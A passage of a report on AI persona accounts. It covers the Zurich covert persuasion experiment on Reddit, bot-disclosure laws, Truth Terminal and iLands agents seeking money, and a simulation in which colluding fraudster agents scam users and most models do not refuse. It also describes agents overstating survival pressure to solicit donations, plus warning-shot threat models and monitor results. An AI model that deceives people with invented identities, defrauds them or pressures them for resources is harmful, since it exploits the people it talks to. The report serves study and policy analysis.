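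The other explanation is that Eliza Labs was using X's data and posting tools without paying for the required access. X forbids automated posting that bypasses its API, but early versions of ElizaOS could post that way with only a username and password. X also suspended pump.fun and several crypto trading tools at about the same time. Those services didn't sell AI characters, so a wider crackdown on data access explains their suspension better than fear of competition does.

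X did have a competitive motive, though. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had acquired X in March 2025 and released its own AI companions in July, weeks after the suspensions. X also bans developers from using its data to train AI models but exempts Grok, xAI's model. But the products overlapped only partly, because xAI's companions were characters inside its own app, while ElizaOS was free software for running personas on many services. X may have had both motives. The best evidence would be how X treated similar customers that didn't compete with it, including whether it demanded the same price and tolerated the same conduct.

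The antitrust claims ended before a court weighed such evidence. In October 2025 the California court sent the case to Texas because Eliza Labs had agreed to a forum selection clause, a contract term that fixes where the parties can sue. In December the Texas court dismissed all the antitrust claims with prejudice, so Eliza Labs can't bring them again. According to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025), Eliza Labs itself had asked for the dismissal.

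The dismissal favours X but doesn't establish why the company suspended the accounts. Eliza Labs may have reached a settlement, decided it would lose, or run short of money. A shortage of money is plausible, since Walters later said his team couldn't afford to fight the ai16z lawsuit.

### Meta's own AI profiles

In 2023 Meta began running its own persona accounts on Instagram and Facebook, labeled as AI. One was Liv, whose bio described a "Proud Black queer momma of 2". Few people noticed the accounts until the end of 2024, when Connor Hayes, a Meta executive, said he expected AI characters to exist on Meta's platforms much as ordinary accounts do.

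Users then found the old profiles and mocked them. In a chat with a Washington Post columnist, Liv wrote that its creators included no Black people, though a model's text is poor evidence of who built it. Meta deleted the profiles in January 2025 and said a bug had stopped people from blocking them. The labels had already made clear that the characters were AI, but many critics objected to the identities Meta had given them.

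### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI personas without telling anyone. From November 2024 to March 2025, their accounts argued with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes the process:

1. A model discarded posts that required recent knowledge.
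2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods. The generic method used only the post. The personalised one added the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
3. The chosen model wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked a winner by comparing them in pairs.
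4. A researcher checked the comment for harmful content, and it appeared after a delay that was usually about 15 minutes.

Personalised comments earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and those from the fine-tuned model 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for people's comments. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that did not later disappear. Excluding the rest would inflate the rates if users were more likely to delete a post when nobody had convinced them. But even if none of the missing posts had produced a delta, the personalised rate would still have been about 8 per cent, assuming posts disappeared equally often under each method. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments in total, also about 8 per cent.

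The accounts' invented identities caused particular anger. They included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A planning document that Willison quotes banned lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona" with past experiences. The people who approved the comments had planned this deception, so their approval did not prevent it.

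The university initially stood by its ethics approval, though the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The university then said the researchers would not publish their results and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

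Reddit announced new rules for bots on 25 March 2026, eleven months after the experiment became public. The rules introduced an "[App]" label for permitted automated accounts, checks on suspicious accounts and better tools for reporting bots, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). The labels began appearing on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

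Reddit asks an account to prove that a human is behind it only if the account shows signs of automation. The user can do this with Face ID or a passkey (a log-in credential stored on a device), and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. This check could stop a spammer who runs thousands of accounts unattended, but a Zurich researcher could have passed it easily because it shows only that a person is present, not that the person wrote the comments.

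### Moltbook, a platform for agents

Moltbook, the forum where agents founded Crustafarianism, had the opposite problem, because people could pose as agents. It opened on 28 January 2026 and registered more than 150,000 agents within three days. It later claimed 1.5 million, but the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, an average of 88 agents each. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that an unsecured database also let people post as any agent.

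*The Moltbook Illusion* relies on OpenClaw's scheduled wake-ups to separate autonomous agents from human-directed ones. It measures how regularly each agent posts with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.1, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 11 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.24. The study classifies agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 per cent were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

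These are percentages of agents, not posts, and they cover only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. The 15.3 per cent is probably too low. If an agent woke every four hours and had a 25 per cent chance of posting each time, with no human involvement, its CoV would be √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, and the study would class it as unclear. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. If its owner's laptop was sometimes off for a day or two, its CoV could pass 1 and the study would class it as human-influenced. The study could also class an agent as autonomous when its owner dictates what it posts on a regular schedule.

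In *Humans on Moltbook*, Propensity Labs used a different approach, based partly on writing style, and estimated that people probably wrote two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. Writing style is an unreliable guide to authorship, and popular posts may be more likely than others to have had human help. Zenity Labs also found that operators could easily control many agents at once, and found no evidence of large-scale autonomous collaboration. Human direction was clearly common on Moltbook, but none of this research reliably measures the share of all posts that people directed.

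### California's bot law

California's bot law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, took effect on 1 July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to deceive someone in California in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote, if the operator intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity. Clear disclosure is a complete defence. The Zurich accounts hid what they were, but the law would not have covered them even if every user had lived in California, because they sold nothing and sought no votes.

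The law also applies only to bots, which California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 17940* (2024) defines as accounts where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person". An operator who approves every post could argue that the posts result from a person's choice. Ayrey probably doesn't need this argument for Truth Terminal, because he has always presented it as AI.

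California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed this gap by covering accounts whose posts are substantially all generative AI output, if a reasonable person could mistake the account for a human. It would have required bots to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025. Another bill became law on 28 September 2026, but it covers only customer service chatbots at businesses with annual revenue above $500 million, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

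### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rules apply even when there is no intent to deceive. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. EU legislators delayed some other parts of the Act but kept this date, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

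The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50 covers. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators are likely to follow them.

Ayrey would probably count as a provider, because he retrained an existing model and runs the result under his own name. Living in New Zealand wouldn't exempt him if people in the EU use the system's output, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. He could easily foresee that Europeans would read a public X account. X has no duty under Article 50 if it only hosts the posts, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve AI labels.

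Two exceptions to the disclosure rule might apply to Truth Terminal. A provider needn't disclose that a bot is AI if this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Regular followers know that Truth Terminal is AI, but a stranger who receives one reply may not. The Commission also exempts AI text that a human has "properly reviewed and sent" as the main person in the conversation. Ayrey reviews the posts, but followers think they are talking to Truth Terminal, so he may not count as that person. This exception doesn't cover an operator who could review posts but doesn't.

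Article 50 also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content, which could affect persona accounts. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Very short outputs such as captions are exempt, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), but it is unclear whether a 200-character post is short enough.

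People who use AI professionally must also label AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest. They can omit the label if someone has substantively reviewed the text, including its facts, and a publicly identifiable person or company takes editorial responsibility. This rule might cover a market commentator such as aixbt. Selecting drafts for humour would not count as substantive review. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

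GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, published before the duties took effect, points out that it was unclear whether Article 50 required a label when agents like or share posts. People may mistake this activity for human opinion.

The table compares how the main rules apply to three ways of running a persona.

| Rule | A person chooses each post and publishes it by hand | A person approves each post and software publishes it | Software publishes posts nobody has read |
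|---|---|---|---|
| X's "Automated" label | Probably not required | Probably required | Required |
| X's approval for AI replies | Probably not required | Unclear | Required |
| California's bot law | Probably doesn't apply | Unclear | Applies if the operator deceives people to influence a sale or vote |
| EU duty to disclose AI in conversations | Unclear if the persona, not the person, is the one talking | Unclear for the same reason | Applies unless the AI is obvious |

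### How well do platforms detect persona accounts?

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day for spam and malicious bot activity, according to Foundation. This figure doesn't show how many such accounts Reddit misses, and most of those removed are probably simple spam accounts rather than sustained personas.

The Zurich experiment is better evidence about personas that try to pass as human. According to the researchers, forum users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, which were posted over four months. But Lee said that Reddit itself had detected many of the accounts. A platform can see log-in records, device details and links between accounts that ordinary readers can't.

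Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many people if bots are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of a million accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of humans. It will flag 18,000 bots and 9,800 people, so more than a third of the flagged accounts will be human. This is a good reason for platforms to ask for verification before banning a flagged account.

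Crude automation is much easier to find. On Moltbook, four accounts posted 32 per cent of all comments, coordinating within fractions of a second, until the platform intervened and their share fell to 0.5 per cent. An account whose posts are approved by a person can avoid such patterns, because someone who reviews drafts between other tasks will publish at irregular times, much like someone writing their own posts.

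## Are persona accounts early evidence of AI gaining influence and resources?

Truth Terminal gained money and a large audience, which people have interpreted in three ways. Some writers on AI safety see it as an early case of an AI system gaining power by persuading people. Sceptics think it mainly shows how crypto traders behave. Ayrey thinks the ideas in the posts mattered more than the model that wrote them. Since 2024, agents have taken over many of the steps that Ayrey did by hand, but agents that ask strangers for money have reportedly earned very little.

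### A warning shot or a crypto story?

A warning shot is a minor failure that shows how a serious one could happen. Some people call Truth Terminal a warning shot, and their argument doesn't require the model to have wanted anything. Its training data gave it a preoccupation that Ayrey had not planned, it posted about that preoccupation, and people who enjoyed the posts supplied a grant, an audience and a token. Humans did the practical work, but this doesn't refute the argument, because a system that can't open a bank account has to work through people.

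According to Pirate Wires, the bot also attached a condition to Andreessen's grant, saying it would make money "only in a way that is aligned with my core goals", which were fart jokes, poetry and the Goatse Singularity. These goals were harmless, but a more capable system with the same kind of access might have harmful ones. An investment firm's AI with a popular social media account, for example, could post to move a price and then trade on the movement.

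Sceptics reply that traders were already looking for jokes to bet on, and Truth Terminal happened to supply one. The bot didn't create GOAT, the holdings in its wallet were gifts from strangers, and the token's market capitalisation was far more than holders could have raised by selling. Without the memecoin boom, the same posts might have brought the bot only a small following and Andreessen's $50,000.

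The sceptics can also point to luck. Suppose 10,000 joke accounts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of inspiring a hugely valuable token. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

One success is therefore likely even if no account has any special skill, and the public hears only about the winner. Very few of the joke accounts in mid-2024 were AI personas, so this argument works only if human-run accounts had a similar chance of success, as the sceptics think they did. The sceptics can accept that AI systems will someday earn money and influence on their own while denying that this case is good evidence of it.

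### Ayrey's answer: better ideas

Ayrey told Agnew that when a model absorbs a large body of text, "the stories themselves have agency", and summed up the idea as "We don't have our memes. Our memes have us." This explains why the goatse joke could pass from Claude to a Llama model, and then to a stranger who made a token out of it. But an idea can't hold a private key or approve a post. People, including Ayrey, did those things, and they are easy to forget when we say that the idea acted.

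Ayrey's practical proposal is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Large AI companies try to control a small number of models, but he would rather have many groups train their own benign personas, so that public discussion becomes too varied for one harmful persona to dominate. Pirate Wires calls this his "memetic theory of alignment".

In March 2025 his research lab, Upward Spiral, was building a training service on this principle. Customers would see what went into a model's training data and choose which behaviour to reward. For instance, an Indigenous community could train a persona on its oral traditions, or a region's residents could train one to help look after the local environment. The lab was also prompting models to write about futures in which AI does not harm people, and collecting their writing as training data.

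Ayrey hoped to add "several trillion" tokens of text like this to future models' training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so another 3 trillion would make up a sixth of the total, easily enough to affect a model. But 3 trillion tokens is roughly the length of 25 million novels. Only machines could write that much, and AI companies could leave it out of their training data.

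The proposal also depends on who decides what counts as benign. Upward Spiral would leave that decision to its customers, and a scammer could use the same methods. A variety of friendly personas might make propaganda less effective, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from emptying a crypto wallet.

Truth Terminal was an early trial. After it began talking in the lab's forum with people interested in AI consciousness and child development, Ayrey noticed "sweet" and generous behaviour. This is weak evidence because he was judging his own model and had a service to sell.

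### The agents that emailed strangers for money

In August and September 2026, journalists and academics received emails from AI agents that offered to do odd jobs and wrote that they needed money to keep running. The agents came from iLands, a platform founded by Kaixin Tang, who had worked at ByteDance. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen such messages in three days, most of them offering research for about $25. One began by correcting a myth about the "404" error message on the recipient's website.

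*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) explains that people set up these agents and iLands gives them the tools to act online. One agent offered to check an article for $20, and another offered to describe what it saw on unsecured surveillance cameras. Jeff Sebo, an academic who writes about AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all of them mentioned his research, and most then asked for a donation or paid work.

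According to a post by Tang, reproduced in Smith (2026), each agent has a balance of iLands "tokens", units of account worth about a tenth of a cent of computing each. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent uses about 230 a day, or 23 cents' worth. At that rate, the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days.

An agent that runs out enters a state called Deep Rest, from which it can recover. When Tang wrote the post, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in this state, or about 0.6 per cent. The company was also paying much of the computing bill. Emails that implied a fight for survival therefore exaggerated the danger.

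*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun describing looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Yun's profile picture resembled a child, and its service had received no orders in 26 days.

A few agents did better. In October 2026, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* gave dollar amounts for five of its 20 featured agents:

- $105 for a contract to improve a business's local visibility online
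- $100 for the rights to a two-song series
- $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel, a railway tunnel in Massachusetts
- $25 for a bassline
- $20 for a fantasy game adventure priced at $13

These add up to $275. At 23 cents per agent per day, computing for the network of 27,000 agents that Tang described would cost that much in about an hour. The page doesn't give the network's total earnings, but the company had good reason to feature its most successful agents.

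The low running costs explain why such emails can still be worth sending. Suppose an agent sends five emails a day and charges $25 for a job. To cover 23 cents a day, the share of emails that lead to a sale must be at least

0.23 / (5 × 25) ≈ 0.0018

or about one in 540. The other 539 recipients get an email they didn't want. Ordinary spam works the same way.

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. It may be true that nobody told a particular agent to email Sebo, but people designed a system in which asking strangers for money was a predictable result. Tang's company gave every agent a balance that shrinks with use, and he wrote that agents should "earn their own living". By October the company was running a programme called First Paycheck.

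### Five tests

Several questions can help separate the three views. The table shows roughly what each view would predict.

| Test | Warning shot | Crypto story | Ayrey's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the money have come without the model's text? | No | Yes, because another joke would have done | Not without the idea, but anyone could have written it |
| Who could spend the money? | The model, or people following its text | People, for their own reasons | People who had taken up the idea |
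| Did it serve an aim the model held steadily? | Yes | No | It served the spread of the idea |
| Did the gains last? | Long enough to be useful | No, they ended with the craze | As long as people repeated the idea |
| Could others repeat them? | Yes, especially with better models | Only in a similar craze | Yes, with another catchy idea |

Pip, one of the best-known iLands agents, is a useful comparison to Truth Terminal. On 9 September 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted about an email from Pip, which described itself as about 12 days old and looking for paid work. The post received 1.19 million views. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes contacting Pip after seeing the post.

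Andreessen probably would not have made his grant without Truth Terminal's posts, which caught his attention. The bot's role in the GOAT money is harder to judge. It supplied the name and the endorsement, but traders have also put large sums into many memecoins with no AI behind them. Without the bot, much of that money would probably have gone into other tokens, and little of it would have reached the bot's wallet.

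Bronsdon's $8 also depended on Pip's text, but probably more on the fact that an AI had written it. A human freelancer could hardly have sold an essay about being a 12-day-old AI agent. An experiment could measure this effect by sending the same requests to randomly chosen people, with an AI label for half the people and a human label for the other half. If the AI label raised more money, donors would be paying partly for novelty.

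Truth Terminal could not spend its money, because people always had custody of the funds. Pip, an iLands agent, came closer to spending for itself, because it uses up its balance whenever it thinks or writes, without anyone approving each charge. But iLands sets the prices and runs the system, so Pip's balance is more like prepaid phone credit than money in a bank.

Truth Terminal kept returning to goatse for months, but that doesn't show it had a consistent goal for its money. Its plans for the money changed depending on who was asking, and it later offered to give the money away. To test for a consistent goal, researchers could restart the model many times, have different people offer it money, and count how often it proposed the same use.

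Pip's aim of paying for its own computing looks steadier, but many other iLands agents wrote about the same aim, which suggests that it came from the platform's design rather than anything particular to Pip. Researchers could test this by giving some agents an unlimited balance. If those agents stopped asking for money, the shrinking balance would explain the requests.

Truth Terminal's GOAT token lost more than 99 per cent of its peak value, but the account still had a large audience a year after the token launched. Influence may therefore be a more lasting gain than the tokens. If all $8 went to Pip's balance, it would pay for about 35 days of computing at the average rate.

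Many developers repeated part of Truth Terminal's success by launching tokenized agents, and some of their tokens reached higher valuations. This boom supports the sceptics more than the warning-shot view, because it raised the prices of tokens whose agents did very little. ai16z, for example, faced a lawsuit over whether an AI had invested the fund's money at all.

Pip's success was repeatable on a small scale. Another iLands agent, Zack Addy, wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who also shared the letter. Zack Addy became the first agent in the company's records with verified dollar earnings. But the novelty wears off quickly when thousands of agents try the same approach. One agent sent journalists a tip about agents trying to sell their services and finding almost no buyers.

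These results fit the sceptics' view of the GOAT money well. The grant and the lasting audience are better evidence for the warning-shot view, because a model's writing helped win both from people who knew they were dealing with an AI. Ayrey's view is the hardest to test, since almost any joke that spreads can be called a powerful idea afterwards.

### A simulation of cooperating fraudsters

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated social network to study what agents could obtain if their operators wanted them to steal, which neither Truth Terminal nor Pip shows. Language models played 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters were instructed to get as many users as possible to transfer money, but they chose their own methods. They could post, comment, send private messages and share information about their targets. Each run started with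 posts from a collection covering 28 kinds of scam, including false investments and charities.

When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, they deceived 41 of the 100 users, compared with 17 when they had no private channel for coordinating. Public cooperation also helped, because fraudsters could comment on one another's posts and make a scam look popular.

More capable models generally defrauded more people. Llama 3.1 70B, which is related to the model behind Truth Terminal, deceived 2 users, GPT-4o deceived 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet deceived 17. Almost none of the models refused to take part. Longer conversations also helped the fraudsters. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 11 per cent of private conversations limited to five rounds and in 60 per cent of those limited to 40.

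The victims were also language models, so these rates don't apply directly to people. The rates also depended heavily on which model played the users. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 deceived 11 users when the users ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, but only 1 when the users also ran on DeepSeek-V3. Small differences may be due to chance, since the same fraudsters deceived between 11 and 15 users across experiments with similar settings. The instructions told the models to commit fraud, so the study is evidence about misuse by people, not about models seeking money on their own.

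The simulation also partly tests Ayrey's proposal. When Ren and colleagues instructed all the ordinary users to warn others about scams, the number of victims fell from 15 to 2. The effect was nearly as strong when they instructed only half of the users to do so.

Adding more benign agents without the instruction worked less well. Ten fraudsters deceived 12 of 100 users, 15 of 200 and 7 of 500. Users benefited mainly from specific warnings, which suggests that a large population of friendly personas would need to watch for harm as well as set a good example.

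Central control worked about as well as shared warnings. A monitoring model that banned suspicious accounts reduced the number of victims from 15 to 3, and it banned no honest users when DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters. These results give a platform good reason to combine central control with diversity, which Ayrey presents as an alternative to control by large companies.

### Agents running a shop and raising money for charity

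Real trials give a better idea of how well agents can handle money. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, set prices, contacted suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

The agent could find unusual products quickly, but it ran the business badly. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and at one point told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

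Later in 2025 Anthropic ran the shop with newer models, better records of stock and costs, and a second agent as manager. Most of the losses stopped. This suggests that agents can improve quickly at running a business, but the tools and the models changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. People could still manipulate the newer agents. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked a similar shop agent into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

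In another trial that began in April 2025, the nonprofit Sage gave four agents their own computers and a shared group chat, and asked them to raise money for charity. The agents chose a charity, set up a fundraising page and promoted it online. They raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. Members of the public watched and could offer advice in the chat.

The agents in both trials did much more of the practical work than Truth Terminal had. But people chose the aim, provided the accounts and could stop the trial at any time. The charity agents never held the donations, which went to the charities. Some donors may also have given because they enjoyed the experiment, as Andreessen had. A useful comparison would be a human team raising money for the same charity with the same publicity.

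### What better models change

AI agents in general no longer need a person at every step, the way Truth Terminal arguably needed Ayrey in 2024. By late October 2026, 5,210 iLands agents had successfully used X through their own connections, according to iLands, and many others had sent emails that no one had individually approved.

The growing number of agents also makes human approval less practical. iLands listed 77,508 active agents that month. If each sent one message a day, reading every message for ten seconds would take about 215 hours, or a full day's work for 27 people. The company could still limit how many messages each agent sends, which would take much less work than reading them. After the complaints, Tang said the company was reviewing such limits, and it added a way for recipients to unsubscribe.

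The argument that agents are too incompetent to handle money is also weaker now. The shop went from steady losses to roughly breaking even or better within a year, and in the fraud simulation there were large differences between weaker and stronger models released only months apart. Owners also have more reason to let a more capable agent make payments alone, so they may hand over control because the agent is useful, without it having to persuade them.

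Better models do not make a token's paper value easier to turn into cash. They also don't change who owns the money or can switch off the servers, unless people choose to give up those powers. An agent's request for money can still reflect its instructions, as in the fraud simulation, or the design of its platform, as at iLands. Tang's claim that nobody directed the emails is as hard for outsiders to check as Ayrey's early claims about Truth Terminal.

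As AI agents become more capable, they may even earn less from novelty. Truth Terminal and Pip both attracted money partly because people were surprised that an AI had asked for it. Once such requests become common, agents will have to earn money by doing useful work or deceiving people, and more capable models should be better at both.
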